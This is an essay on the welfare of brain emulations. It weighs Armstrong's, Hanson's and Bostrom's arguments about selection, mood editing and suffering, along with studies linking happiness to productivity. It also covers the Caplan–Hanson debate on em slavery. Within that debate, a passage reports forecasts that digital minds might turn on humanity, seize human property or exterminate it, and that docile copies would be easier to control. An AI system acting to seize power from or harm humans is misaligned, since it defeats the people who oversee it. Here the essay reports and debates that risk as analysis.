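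Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats pursue something that hurt. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment to find out which brain cells were responsible. They introduced light sensitivity into certain cells in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of an electrified rod, a laser switched those cells on. Ordinary rats touched the rod a few times, then tried to bury it and kept away, averaging fewer than two shocks a day. Rats with the laser averaged about fourteen. When the researchers put a barrier in front of the rod, these rats repeatedly climbed over it to reach the rod.

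Nguyen and Berridge tested whether the rats put up with the shocks because the laser felt good. They let rats switch on the laser themselves, without shocks. About 40 per cent never did, yet those rats had earlier touched the rod nearly as often as the others. The attraction still depended on the laser. On a day when the rod was live but the laser was off, contacts fell to less than a quarter of their previous level, and they rose again when the laser came back.

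That last result limits what the experiment can tell us about ems. The rats did not develop a lasting attraction to pain, and no laser would be stimulating an em's brain. The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats splits between wanting and liking as departures from the norm, often caused by artificial interference or by conditions such as addiction. A rat's attraction to a rod is also quite different from a person's considered wish to stay alive.

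Armstrong's argument can still hold because it doesn't require the split between drive and enjoyment to be common. A lender searching millions of people for the most willing worker could find one whose drive far exceeded her enjoyment, and copying would make her common. It is less clear whether she would be a good employee, since people with strong cravings may not honor their contracts.

### What the wish to live is evidence of

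In a 2014 LessWrong discussion, one side argued that wanting to live is imperfect evidence of a good life, and that wanting more copies of oneself or wanting to run faster would be stronger evidence. The other side asked what could count as evidence against a good life. It argued that once a population explosion is under way, ems who want copies multiply however miserable they are, so we should expect to find willing ems whether or not their lives are good.

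Wanting to live can be evidence of a good life, but it stops being evidence once selection has removed everyone who doesn't want to live. Suppose that 95 per cent of people with good lives want to go on living, and 60 per cent of people with bad ones. If you think a stranger's life is equally likely to be good or bad, learning that she wants to live raises the chance that it is good to 95/(95 + 60), or 61 per cent. Now suppose that everyone in an em city wants to live, because the lines that didn't have died out. Both figures are then 100 per cent, so learning that a resident wants to live doesn't change the chance that her life is good. The supposedly stronger tests fail for the same reason, because selection has favoured willingness to make copies.

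To judge the city, you would need to know who got in and why. If willing people were mostly happy at the start, as in the example with 90 content founders, the residents may well be happy now. Better evidence would be something selection has affected less directly, such as mood reports taken at random moments, or whether ems would skip an hour of their lives if they could do so without penalty.

This reasoning is awkward for Armstrong because it also applies to us. Evolution has been selecting animals that avoid death for hundreds of millions of years, so our own wish to live is also doubtful evidence that we are happy. This gives Hanson's charge about our ancestors some force. If a love of life proves little about whether ems are happy, it proves little about medieval peasants or us, and we have to judge by how our days feel.

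People can find it hard to say whether their own lives are worth living. In the comments on Armstrong's post, a middle-aged translator couldn't tell whether the good in 56 years had outweighed the bad, and saw no reason why anyone would create another person to live the same life. But the translator didn't want to die, citing a husband, a cat, a holiday to look forward to and the expectation that death would be nasty. Another commenter said they knew several people who thought their own lives weren't worth living but stayed alive to make the world better.

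These are reasons to continue a life that has already started, and copying an em starts a new one. The distinction is less clear for ems than for babies, because a copy wakes up with the original's attachments and so has reasons to continue from its first moment. However, it may not have the people or things it is attached to. A copy of the translator would remember the husband and the cat, but they would both be living with somebody else.

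### Copies that end with the task

Some ems would hardly live long enough to have such regrets. Bostrom expects, according to the summary of his book in *Superintelligence 18*, that it will often be convenient to make a copy and turn it off later, which in a sense kills a person. He thinks very short lives might also suit some kinds of work for other reasons. For instance, a firm could save an em when she is rested and keen, then start every shift from that file.

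In his talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson describes an em who makes a thousand copies every day, only one of whom continues to the next day. If each copy works for two hours and the one who continues also has fourteen hours off, the copies together experience 2,000 hours of work and 14 of leisure. More than 99 per cent of the experience is work, but the survivor remembers a life of leisure. He can honestly say that his life is delightful, because he has no memory of the work done by the other 999 copies.

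Other ems would live long enough to build a career and then lose it. In his blog post *Ems Like Alters?*, Hanson repeats a 2008 forecast that firms would make millions of cheap copies of each expensively trained em and evict them from their bodies when the training became obsolete. "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well," he wrote. Because the copies share one set of skills, they could all become useless at about the same time.

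A slump could do the same. In the earlier example, 2,500 ems each earn just their $1 running cost. If demand drops by a fifth, so that the first em could earn $40 an hour instead of $50, the wage covers the running cost of only 1,600. The other 900 need savings, charity or a much slower computer. An owner could also pause these ems and store their files, which costs far less than running them, but a paused em lives again only if somebody later pays to run it.

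### Fear and the lost future

Hanson replied to Armstrong that any competitive future contains plenty of death if we define the word broadly enough, but that this doesn't mean individuals would often feel terror, which "depends far more on framing and psychology". In the talk, he says a short-lived copy could think that it is about to die and that this is terrible, or it could think that it just won't remember what it did. He expects ems to adopt the second attitude because it helps them get along.

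He supports this by comparing copies to alters, the separate personalities that some people with a psychiatric disorder seem to have. In *Ems Like Alters?* he argues that alters have their own beliefs, values and memories, yet the public accepts that clinicians try to get rid of them quickly. He expects clans of copies to treat their members the same way, adopting whatever attitude to ending lives makes the clan most productive. The comparison is shaky, since a therapist who helps two personalities merge hasn't obviously killed either of them.

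Hanson is probably right that many ems would not be afraid of ending. They might feel calm about it, and an employer could pause a copy without warning. But an attitude that spreads because it is useful may still be false, so the copies' calm can't show that they lose nothing.

It also fits badly with one part of Armstrong's picture. An em who desperately wants to live should be the least likely to accept deletion calmly. Selection may not produce many such ems, because further copies come from a willingness to multiply rather than from a copy's love of its own life. An em who cares about the survival of its line might not worry much about the deletion of any one member. This makes mass terror less likely than Armstrong's title suggests, but an em who is calm about dying can still be miserable while alive.

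Even a fearless death may deprive someone of a future they would have enjoyed. This loss looks small for the two-hour copy. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's memories, character and plans, and nearly all of these carry on in the copy who goes home. After twenty years apart, two copies would have different friends and projects, so deleting one would be much more like an ordinary death. If the deleted em's remaining years would have been wretched, it loses no happiness, but its wish to go on living is still denied.

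Armstrong and someone who gives absolute priority to suffering would therefore judge the same shutdown differently. Armstrong counts the deaths against the em world separately from any pain. On the strictest suffering-focused view, painlessly deleting a million miserable ems is an improvement, however much they wanted to live. People who care about suffering but also respect what others want would find it much harder to approve. In a competitive economy, the improvement might not last long. A firm usually shuts down obsolete workers to free the hardware for newer ones, and if it chooses the new ems for the same willingness, they may be no happier than the ems they replace.

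## Bostrom's workers whose mood is set for output

Hanson and Armstrong both assume that an em mostly inherits its feelings from the person scanned. Bostrom (2014) drops that assumption in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage of his book *Superintelligence*. An em's brain is software, so somebody could change its mood with the digital equivalent of a drug or an operation. We then couldn't infer how it feels from its wage or from the temperament of the person scanned.

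### Who turns the dial

Bostrom imagines a competitive economy with little regulation, where investors want the best return on their em workers. If adjusting mood is easy, they will pick whichever mood makes an em most productive. How happy ems are therefore depends on which moods increase output. Their surroundings don't matter, since an owner can make an em anxious in a virtual palace or delighted in a bare cell.

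Bostrom warns readers not to judge the workers' lives by asking how they themselves would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw the people they love. Most of us would hate it, but the workers might not, because their moods, unlike those of most people, can be edited.

Bostrom could be right that mood is easy to adjust even if Hanson is right to assume that brains will stay too hard to understand for anyone to redesign them much. Doctors prescribed antidepressants for decades without a settled account of how they work. An investor could likewise give each of a thousand copies of one em a different dose and keep the most productive copy. But Hanson's assumption rules out finer changes, such as removing the misery from anxiety while keeping the vigilance.

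Ems might not refuse to have their moods set, either. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, one participant expected that people facing starvation would agree to extensive changes to their minds if someone merely promised not to leave them in abject pain. An em that owned itself would face similar pressure if its pay only just covered its running costs, because a mood that made it work worse would leave it unable to cover them.

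### Why human happiness is a poor guide

Bostrom reports that in worldwide surveys most people call themselves "quite happy" or "very happy", with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Other surveys measure how often people have recently had various good and bad feelings. These give a net affect, or balance of good feeling over bad, of about 0.52 on a scale from -1 to 1.

The net affect figure is easier to interpret because its scale has a zero. Suppose, to simplify, that it is the share of time people feel good minus the share they feel bad, with no neutral time. A score of 0.52 then means feeling good 76 per cent of the time and bad 24 per cent. If the good and bad moments are equally intense, anyone whose exchange rate is above about 3.2 must judge that the bad outweighs the good in this average life.

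Bostrom introduces these figures by saying that human feelings during working hours are moderately relevant to ems, but the figures describe people's lives in general. People probably feel worse at work than they do in general. In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022) cite research finding that work is among the unhappiest things people do in countries like Britain and the United States.

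Bostrom doesn't think we can learn much about ems from the survey figures. An em might work harder than we do but never be ill or hungry, and he thinks comparing these conditions matters little when an owner can change how the em feels about them. He takes another argument more seriously. If people in most times, places and occupations have been at least moderately happy, then moderate happiness may be useful to minds like ours, and it might be useful to ems for the same reason. But he replies that a disposition that helped hunter-gatherers on the African savannah may not help an edited mind in a virtual office. He hopes ems would be at least as happy as past workers, but sees no compelling reason to expect it.

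### Cheerfulness as advertising

Bostrom also suggests why people might be happier than their work requires. In a small group, a cheerful person appears to be healthy, on good terms with others and confident that things will continue to go well, so others want that person as a friend or ally. Evolution could therefore have favoured a bias towards cheerfulness even if a gloomier person would have gathered just as much food.

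If so, an em's cheerfulness would be safe only as long as it remained socially useful. Direct control of mood threatens that usefulness, because once an owner can make any em cheerful, its cheerfulness no longer gives a customer or colleague much evidence that its life is going well. People might still respond to it, as we respond to a warm voice in a recorded message, and ems with unedited human brains would presumably do the same. But then the owner needs the em only to sound cheerful, unless faking cheerfulness is harder than feeling it.

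Bostrom speculates that joyful workers may be prone to flights of fancy that most employers don't want. He suggests that a sullen or anxious determination to get on with the job and avoid mistakes might be the most productive attitude in most lines of work.

He illustrates how bad this could be with a runner on a steep treadmill, muscles aching and lungs gasping for air. The timer shows more than 49 years until the next break, which will also be the runner's death. The passage ends, "You wish you had not been born." Bostrom then describes the opposite, with ems working in clean, comfortable clothes on a terrace in a spring forest or beside a blue lagoon, without noise, draughts or insects. If the best state for most jobs is "joyful eagerness", he writes, the em economy could be "quite paradisiacal".

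The scenery adds little to Bostrom's argument because mood matters more, but participants in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion had a useful exchange about it. One argued that ems who cared about nice surroundings would lose out to ems who were completely indifferent to them and put all their attention into their jobs. Hanson replied that surroundings can be luxurious without being overly distracting. In a separate comment, someone argued that people need something to be enthusiastic about more than they need comfort or luxury. An employer could well want workers to be enthusiastic, as long as the enthusiasm is for their work.

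### Do happy people work better?

Oswald, Proto and Sgroi, in *Happiness and productivity*, tested in the laboratory whether happiness makes people more productive. They cheered up randomly chosen participants, with a comedy clip in the main experiment and with chocolate, fruit and drinks in another, then gave everyone a mathematical task that paid by results. Across three styles of experiment, the people who had been cheered up were about 12 per cent more productive. Participants who had recently been through a bereavement or a serious illness in the family were less happy and less productive, but that comparison is weaker evidence because grief can disrupt work in ways unrelated to mood.

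This is hard to explain with a purely social account of cheerfulness, because a better mood helped the participants do sums even though they had no customer to charm.

For six months in 2017 and 2018, Bellet and colleagues emailed telesales workers at British Telecom once a week to ask how happy they had felt that week, with five faces to choose from. The company's records showed how much each worker sold. Of 1,793 workers at 11 call centres, 1,157 answered often enough for the analysis. The most common answer was the unhappiest face, and the average was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

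A good week of sales might make workers happy, so the researchers used the British weather to test whether happiness itself increases sales. Windows covered anywhere from 3 to 59 per cent of the call centres' outside walls, and rain, fog and snow lowered workers' mood in the buildings where they could see the weather. Customers rang from all over the country, so gloomy weather outside one call centre shouldn't have changed who was calling it.

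A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to gloomy weather lowered happiness by about 0.2 points and sales by about 2.5 per cent. Dividing the change in sales by the change in happiness gives the effect of a one-point rise in happiness, which the researchers put at about 12 per cent, or three extra sales on a base of 25 a week. This matches the laboratory figure only by coincidence, since that figure compares two groups and this one is a rate per point. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from less than one extra sale a week to about six.

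The gain came mostly from turning more calls into sales. Happier workers didn't take fewer breaks or do more overtime. The effect was close to zero for routine order-taking. *How we feel matters at work* (2023), the Wellbeing Research Centre's summary of the study, gives a figure closer to 20 per cent for complex tasks such as negotiating or selling bundles of products. Happiness also helped more in weeks when customers were generally dissatisfied. Bellet and colleagues think happiness mainly improved workers' social skills, though they can't tell whether happy workers were nicer to customers or just better at persuading them.

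So an owner would have a reason to make em salespeople happy. The owner would have no such reason with em order-takers, but would lose nothing by making them happy too.

### The case for a slightly gloomy proofreader

The psychologist Joseph Forgas, in *Don't Worry, Be Sad!*, reviews many experiments in which bad moods improved memory, reduced errors of judgement or increased motivation, and sometimes made people more effective with others. He argues that a good mood leads people to rely on what they already think, while a bad mood turns their attention to what is in front of them. In a field experiment that Forgas and two colleagues published in 2009, shoppers leaving a small Sydney shop remembered more of the trinkets on the counter on gloomy days than on bright ones. The effect of weather on output might therefore depend on the job, with rain reducing a call centre's sales but improving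 a stock-taker's work.

The evidence is mixed. *Eyewitness memory*, an experiment on recall of an unemotional event, found that a negative mood while watching didn't affect how many correct details people remembered if they were in a neutral mood when recalling it. A negative mood during recall made their memory worse.

Forgas also limits his claim, telling Science News' *The bright side of sadness* that "temporary, mild negative feelings" have important benefits. A slightly sad proofreader is in a very different state from the workers in Bostrom's scenario, and these experiments give no reason to think that her work would keep improving as she became more miserable. But an em economy could make a temporary mood permanent. If slightly gloomy ems check contracts best, their owners might keep billions of them that way for as long as they run.

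### From small moods to edited minds

All this evidence concerns small changes in ordinary people's happiness. The weather moved happiness by a fraction of a point, but an owner might want to move an em from 4, the British Telecom average, to 10. If each point adds 12 per cent, those six points would nearly double its sales. If each adds 1.4 per cent, the figure Bellet and colleagues got by simply comparing a worker's happier and unhappier weeks, the total gain would be about 9 per cent. They believe the smaller estimate is biased downwards, but their data don't show what happens at 10, and extremely happy workers may be less productive.

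Editing might also separate mood from the attention and behaviour that usually accompany it in humans. Bellet and colleagues discuss research on "emotional labour", the work of managing one's feelings in front of customers, which suggests that unhappy employees find it taxing to fake good cheer. An engineer who could remove that strain could sell an em that acts cheerful without feeling cheerful. Someone might also find a way to give a contented em the careful attention that Forgas associates with low mood. We can't learn from human studies which of these edits is possible, because the participants all had the usual connections between mood, attention and behaviour.

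The studies should therefore be a better guide to early ems, whose owners could do little more than drug them, than to later ones. They also give some reason to doubt that misery is the best setting for most jobs. But Bostrom claims only that it might be, and a few months of data from call centres can't settle the question.

### A small share of miserable work

For someone who gives priority to suffering, most jobs aren't the main concern. Suppose there are a trillion ems, and an hour of contented work counts as +1 and an hour of work in serious distress as -10. The table gives the exchange rate at which suffering outweighs happiness across the economy.

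| Share of work best done in distress | Ems in distress at any moment | Exchange rate above which the economy is worse than nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1 billion | about 100 |
| 1 per cent | 10 billion | 9.9 |
| 5 per cent | 50 billion | 1.9 |
| 10 per cent | 100 billion | 0.9 |

At 1 per cent, the ems in distress outnumber the people alive today. At 10 per cent, the economy is worse than nothing even if happiness and suffering are weighed equally. All these numbers depend on the -10, which nobody knows how to measure.

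Competition among ems makes small differences in output matter more than they do in a human firm. Suppose ems earn 1 per cent more than they cost to run, and a contented proofreader earns 2 per cent less than an anxious one because she misses more errors. She can't pay for her hardware. A human employer might not notice the difference, or might tolerate it because he likes her. In Bostrom's scenario, that difference determines how she feels, though the same pressure would make every salesperson happy if happy ones sold even slightly more.

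Employers lose nothing by letting ems feel good in jobs where mood doesn't affect output. The near-zero result for order-taking suggests that there could be a lot of such work. A rule that ems must feel good unless the job requires otherwise would then cost employers very little and wouldn't need harsh enforcement, but it wouldn't protect ems in jobs where distress raises output.

### Could good feelings do all the work?

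Perhaps no job requires distress. The philosopher David Pearce has long argued that minds could run on gradients of well-being, with better and worse states that all feel good. A mistake would make an em less blissful, and it would correct the mistake to regain the lost bliss. On this view, differences between states motivate us, so an engineer could raise the whole scale without changing behaviour.

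Raising an em's mood by the same amount in every hour can leave its incentive to work quickly unchanged. Suppose an em has two hours and one task. Each hour of work feels like -2, an hour of rest feels like 0, and finishing gives a burst of satisfaction worth +3. If the em finishes in one hour and rests for the other, its total is -2 + 3 + 0 = 1. If it drags the task out over both hours, its total is -2 - 2 + 3 = -1, so it works quickly. Now add 4 to every hour, which makes work +2 and rest +4. Working quickly gives 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 and dragging the task out gives 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the em still works quickly, but now it never has a bad hour.

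This breaks down if the employer switches the em off as soon as it finishes the task, because the em then gets no rest. With unpleasant work, it still prefers to finish in one hour, for a total of 1 instead of -1. With pleasant work, finishing quickly gives 5 and dragging the task out gives 7, so a happy copy has a reason to dawdle. An employer could avoid this by letting the copy enjoy its second hour, which uses an hour of hardware time, or by carefully designing the gradients so that quick work is more satisfying. If finishing in one hour gives +6 instead of +3, working quickly gives 8 and is again the better choice.

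The example also assumes that ems act to feel as good as possible overall. The rats that kept returning to an electrified rod show that brains don't always work that way. If wanting can drive behaviour without liking, an owner could increase an em's drive without changing how it feels, which might make both distress and happiness unnecessary.

Forgas's findings are a harder problem for Pearce's idea. If a low mood makes people attend more closely to detail, the level of mood matters as well as the differences between moods. Raising an em's whole mood scale could then make it a worse proofreader even if every incentive stayed the same. But this attention might depend either on feeling bad or only on feeling worse than usual, in which case a slightly less blissful em would do just as well. Experiments that compare sad people with cheerful ones don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

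Medical evidence doesn't settle the question either. People born unable to feel bodily pain tend to be injured often and die young, but they lack the warning signal altogether, whereas Pearce wants to keep it and change how it feels. Pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people still sense pain but don't find it unpleasant, is closer to his proposal. It shows that the sensation can occur without the unpleasantness, but the condition usually has odd side effects, and nobody has shown that someone could do demanding work for years with only pleasant warnings.

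### A way out, and someone to step in

Bostrom briefly proposes two safeguards. He wants somebody or something to be able to intervene if the economy starts heading for dystopia. He also suggests giving ems a way to bail out "into death and oblivion" if life becomes permanently worse than not existing.

He doesn't say who would operate the escape hatch. Suppose each em has a button that deletes it. The runner on the treadmill would press it, and the employer would replace him with a copy of someone who wouldn't. The button would spare some ems much suffering, but it would also select for Armstrong's workers, who cling to life whether or not they are happy. An owner able to set moods might also be able to remove the urge to press the button. Deletion must also cover the em's saved files, or the employer can start the same em again.

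A single hatch for the whole economy avoids the selection problem but creates a worse one, because somebody would have to decide that life had become bad enough for everyone and would then kill the contented along with the miserable. This person would be very like the ruler in Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism, who has a weapon that could painlessly kill everyone.

The power to intervene seems more useful, since whoever held it could change an em's mood instead of ending its life. They would have to be able to overrule firms that profit from distress, reach places where those firms might hide, and know which ems were suffering.

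### Reading feelings from function

A proposal called Access Monitor Prevent is meant to supply that knowledge. It would allow advanced digital minds only if we can tell what they feel, and would then keep them out of states that involve suffering.

A digital system gains the access by passing a test. It passes if a series of small changes could connect it to a normal human being, with each step replacing no more than a tenth of the brain with artificial parts while everything continues to function as before. The replacements only have to be possible under the laws of nature, so nobody has to carry them out.

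The philosopher David Chalmers offers an argument for why passing should be evidence about experience. Suppose a woman is looking at a red apple, and the fully artificial brain at the end of her series would see it as green. Somewhere along the series, the experience must change from red to green. Engineers could then switch her back and forth across that point, so that the apple flickered between the two colours. But her brain would function the same way throughout, so if asked, she would say that nothing had changed. It is hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could miss this. The proponents conclude that a conscious system at the end of the series probably has experiences much like those of the human at the beginning. The same reasoning applies to pain.

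A critic could answer that the change might be spread evenly over the series, with no single step large enough to notice. The argument also concerns only what a digital mind would feel if it were conscious, so Searle could accept it and still deny that ems feel anything.

If the argument works, monitors can look for the signs of suffering known from people, such as speech, behaviour and brain activity, and stop an em before it enters such a state. The proponents think this is a moral reason to prefer emulation to other routes to digital minds. An em copies a human brain's organisation, so it has a good chance of passing, while present machine-learning systems are built so differently that they would almost certainly fail. Someone worried about suffering might still hesitate, because the same technology would make an em economy possible.

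Mood editing also complicates the test. The basic version forbids simply deleting an em's pain centre, because the em would no longer match any normal human. Raising the whole scale of feeling, as Pearce's idea requires, could also prevent a match, so the edit that might free ems from suffering would make it harder to check whether it had worked. The test's proponents consider relaxing the rule, for example by comparing ems with humans who have taken drugs that relieve pain or improve concentration. That would cover the crude edits an early owner could make, but probably not a thorough redesign.

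They also consider changing what an em thinks about its discomfort. A marathon runner in pain may not be suffering in the morally important sense, because she endorses the pain as part of what she is trying to do. An employer could try to give a treadmill em the same attitude. The proponents admit this looks like brainwashing, but add that anyone who makes a digital mind for a purpose is already shaping how it thinks.

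They also concede that strict rules are less likely to be adopted, and suggest that the policy could reduce suffering even in places that adopted it alone. In a competitive em economy, a firm that followed it alone would lose nothing in jobs where contented ems work best. But it would lose business to its rivals in jobs where distressed ems are more profitable, which are the jobs where the policy is needed.

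## Caplan and Hanson on ems as slaves

An employer who wants distressed workers has to stop them from quitting, and the surest way is to own them. In the summer of 2016, Hanson and his friend Bryan Caplan argued on their blogs about whether most ems would be slaves. Caplan thought they would, while Hanson accepted that some might be but saw no good reason to expect that most would. Both were making forecasts, and neither gives priority to reducing suffering.

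### Caplan's forecast

The dispute began with a passage in *The Age of Em* where Hanson noted that employers today hardly ever use pain on workers in advanced industrial jobs. He inferred that pain is a poor motivator for such work and that em employers would seldom use it either. Caplan replied on Econlib that employers don't hurt free workers because those workers would leave. He thought fear of execution powerfully motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't leave.

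In July Caplan explained why he expected a large majority of ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argued that most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Humans would decide which brains to copy and where the copies woke up, and with no moral or legal barrier they would consider only their own interests. The only selfish reason he could think of not to enslave a worker was that an owner doesn't know how much the worker can do and so can't tell when she is holding back. Copying solves that problem, he argued, because the owner can run a few dozen copies, give them "life-or-death incentives", record what they achieve, and make every later copy match the record or suffer. Caplan expected this to last, because kindness would cost more as ems multiplied and because owners would have bred them for docility, like farm animals.

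A docile slave also takes fewer resources to control, because nobody has to torture or scare her, as Caplan pointed out in another Econlib post in July 2016. He thought she would be safer too, because ems with ordinary human characters might turn on humanity, and at em speeds a small risk adds up fast. If each em generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in a year, the chance over the year would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40 per cent. Caplan and Hanson debated in public that October, and according to Caplan on Econlib (2016), Hanson eventually gave a 30 per cent chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation.

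Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he isn't objecting on their behalf. If they aren't conscious, he wrote, they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. He called his scenario "a great outcome" because humans would be rich and safe. But in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a short assessment on his blog Bet On It, he says that if ems are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". People who think a faithful em would be conscious can therefore take his forecast as a warning, though he didn't intend it as one.

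Hanson replied in a comment on Econlib in June 2016 that giving moral value only to creatures made of the right atoms was "a bizarrely numerological moral theory". One of Caplan's readers made a neater objection, which was that the trial copies have to respond to threats for the test to work, and responding to threats looks like a sign of fear. Searle wouldn't accept such behaviour as proof of feeling, so the objection doesn't refute Caplan, but it is a reason to be less confident than he is.

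### Hanson's replies

Hanson said he had been careful not to rule out that ems would be slaves. In a reply that Caplan reprinted on Econlib in June 2016, he wrote that most people in history weren't slaves, even under strong competition, and that Soviet and Nazi slave workers weren't known for their output. He then read up on the economics of slavery and wrote *The Future of Slavery*, a long post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

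The post treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights, which an owner can use in different ways. Under full control, the owner dictates nearly everything and threatens pain, as on a galley or in a cotton field. Under mixed control, the slave decides many details of her work and keeps some of what she earns. This was more common for domestic slaves and in complex jobs. Under a debt arrangement, she chooses her own job and home but owes the owner a fixed sum or a share of her income. An owner can also sell the rights back to the slave or her associates for a ransom.

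Hanson thinks full control is the main reason to dislike slavery, and that such control is inefficient in most modern jobs, where motivation matters and a resentful worker can do a lot of damage. He expects em jobs to be even more complex. He argues that in most of them, an investor would do about as well by lending to a worker and collecting the debt as by owning her.

Hanson gives several other reasons to expect little slavery. War produced most slaves in the past, and he expects war to stay rare. An em who becomes poor can run more slowly instead of selling herself into slavery. The first scans would destroy the brain, and he expects the people scanned to be successful volunteers in a world that forbids slavery. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he argues that either these people expect decent treatment or somebody kills them against their will.

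Hanson found that psychologists class docility with passivity, which is most strongly associated with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. He found no data on how much slave buyers valued docility. But he found that buyers in the American South paid more for slaves with a guarantee that they wouldn't run away, so they seem to have cared about something close to it.

Caplan wrote on Econlib in June 2016 that if owners copied the most robot-like people and enslaved them, at least 90 per cent of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan marked them 80 per cent wrong. Hanson counted the same marks and got 63 per cent, about half of which came from Caplan's belief that ems would have no human personality and would never disagree with each other.

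Hanson's appeal to history is weaker than it looks. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, complained that the review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. The review's figure of about 10 per cent for slaves in the American South is too low, since about a third of the people in the slave states were slaves in the 1860 census. Hanson's own account of why slave populations usually shrank between wars raises a more serious problem. He says that raising a child took so long that owners seldom found it worthwhile, but this reason doesn't apply to ems, which don't have to be raised.

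Hanson concedes a version of this. If the law allows slavery and somebody enslaves even one productive em, he writes, her copies could fill a whole slave sector. The first volunteers' good terms would then protect very few ems. The number of jobs that slaves do better than free workers would matter much more.

### When pain pays

The economist Stefano Fenoaltea modelled this question for human slaves in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984). The model divides labour into effort and care. Pain and close supervision extract effort but are bad at producing care, because fear and anger leave people too agitated for work that needs attention. Fenoaltea cites an estimate, which historians have since questioned, that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack even fire their rifles. An owner therefore does best using threats for work that is mostly effort and easy to watch,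 and ordinary rewards for work that needs care.

Plantation gangs and mines both fit the model. According to the National Humanities Center, planters split cultivation into simple tasks that field hands did in lockstep, under an overseer or driver who carried a whip. Fenoaltea describes some mines in which unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pick-men at the seam were all free. In the Colombian Chocó, where separating precious metal from loose deposits took care, many slaves gained their freedom.

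In a simple model, the same threat can raise output in one job and lower it in another. Let output be eᵃ × c¹⁻ᵃ, where e is effort, c is care, and a is the weight of effort in the job. Effort and care both equal 1 for a free worker. Suppose a threat raises effort by 20 per cent and lowers care by 20 per cent.

| Em's job | Weight of effort (a) | Output under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Typing figures from receipts into a database | 0.9 | 15 per cent higher |
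| A job that is half effort, half care | 0.5 | 2 per cent lower |
| Designing a new kind of pump | 0.2 | 13 per cent lower |

With these numbers, threats raise output only if a is above about 0.55. Even an owner who knew exactly what the pump designer could do would lose money by frightening her. Caplan overlooks this when he treats ignorance of a worker's ability as the only selfish reason not to enslave her.

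The typist is in more danger. Suppose a free typist costs $1 an hour to run and earns $1. A threatened typist costs $1.05 an hour, because watching her adds 5 cents, but she does 1.15 hours' worth of typing in that time. Owners will keep copying her until an hour's worth of typing sells for 91 cents, and at that price the free typist can't pay for her hardware. Competition also leaves the owners with no extra profit, so the whole gain goes to whoever wants the receipts typed.

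In other jobs, slavery might die out because it would earn owners nothing. Fenoaltea notes that owning people is pointless where labour is so abundant that a worker produces only her subsistence, and Hanson expects the em economy to end up close to that. An owner's profit would shrink as copying pushed wages down, so owning ems would be most profitable at the beginning, when Caplan expects humans to control everything. One of Hanson's readers added that if ems earn only 0.1 per cent more than they cost, even very cheap surveillance would use up the surplus.

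There may be few em typists to worry about, because jobs that are repetitive and easy to check are also easy to hand over to ordinary software. Threats also worked best on heavy physical labour, and most em work would be mental. Fenoaltea notes that anger makes people more efficient at physical tasks but not at mental ones.

### Watching, restoring and trial runs

Perfect monitoring would make it easier to threaten the typist, since a program could count her keystrokes and check her figures. It would help the pump designer's owner less, because he could record her every thought and still not know whether she had missed a better design.

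Owners would also have to supervise their ems. In a comment on Caplan's July post, Peter McCluskey pointed out that if a human checked on typical ems once a day, the ems would experience three or four years between visits, about as long as a shipowner once waited to hear from sailors on the longest voyages. So the owner would need em supervisors and would have to motivate them as well. McCluskey expected these supervisors to show their staff some empathy, for the same reasons human managers do.

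Caplan's trial copies have a similar limit. An owner can use them to measure how fast a typist can type, and the figure stays useful as long as there are receipts to type. But once a trial copy has designed a good pump, that job is done, and the owner can learn little from the trial about how long the next, different problem should take.

Backups lower the cost of cruelty to owners in every job, because an owner who works an em to death can reload the file, whereas the owner of a human slave lost the slave. Reloading also erases the em's memory of being punished, so the owner would have to frighten her again unless he had saved her after the fright. The reader who worried about surveillance costs suggested that an owner could bring up one em under extreme punishment, copy her, and threaten the copies with punishment he didn't intend to carry out. The cost of the cruelty, like that of a law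 course, would then be almost nothing per copy. Each copy might spend her whole working life afraid without anyone needing to hurt her.

The same tools can also make cruelty pointless, because an owner can look for a worker, and a moment in her life, that needs no threats. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation named Emma whose makers test her in many states of mind. For a lot of office work, she is most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is back from a nice holiday. An owner who can start every shift from that moment has little reason to threaten her. The pump designer would very probably work from a file like this. The typist might work from this kind of file or from one driven by threats, depending on which types faster.

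Caplan's forecast involves less suffering than it seems to if breeding ems for docility works, since docile ems would work without threats. Most of the pain would then fall on the trial copies, which would be about one em in 20,000 if there were 50 for every million workers.

### The willing servant

A reader of Caplan's July post asked why employers wouldn't copy people who enjoy servitude, which he thought would remove the moral problem. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2007) defends a similar idea in *The ethics of robot servitude*. He argues that it can be permissible to build robots that are as intelligent as we are and want to serve us. Critics compare this to engineering human babies to be eager servants. Petersen replies that few ethical views can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that the explanations they do offer don't apply to robots.

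In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that builds an artificial person to order, from metal and plastic or from biological molecules, with whatever appetites the customer chooses. In *Is it good for them too?* (2016), he suggests that being designed to serve may be very good for the servant. It is hard to say who is wronged when such a servant is made. She gets what she wants, and the design didn't deprive her of a freer life, since she wouldn't have existed without it.

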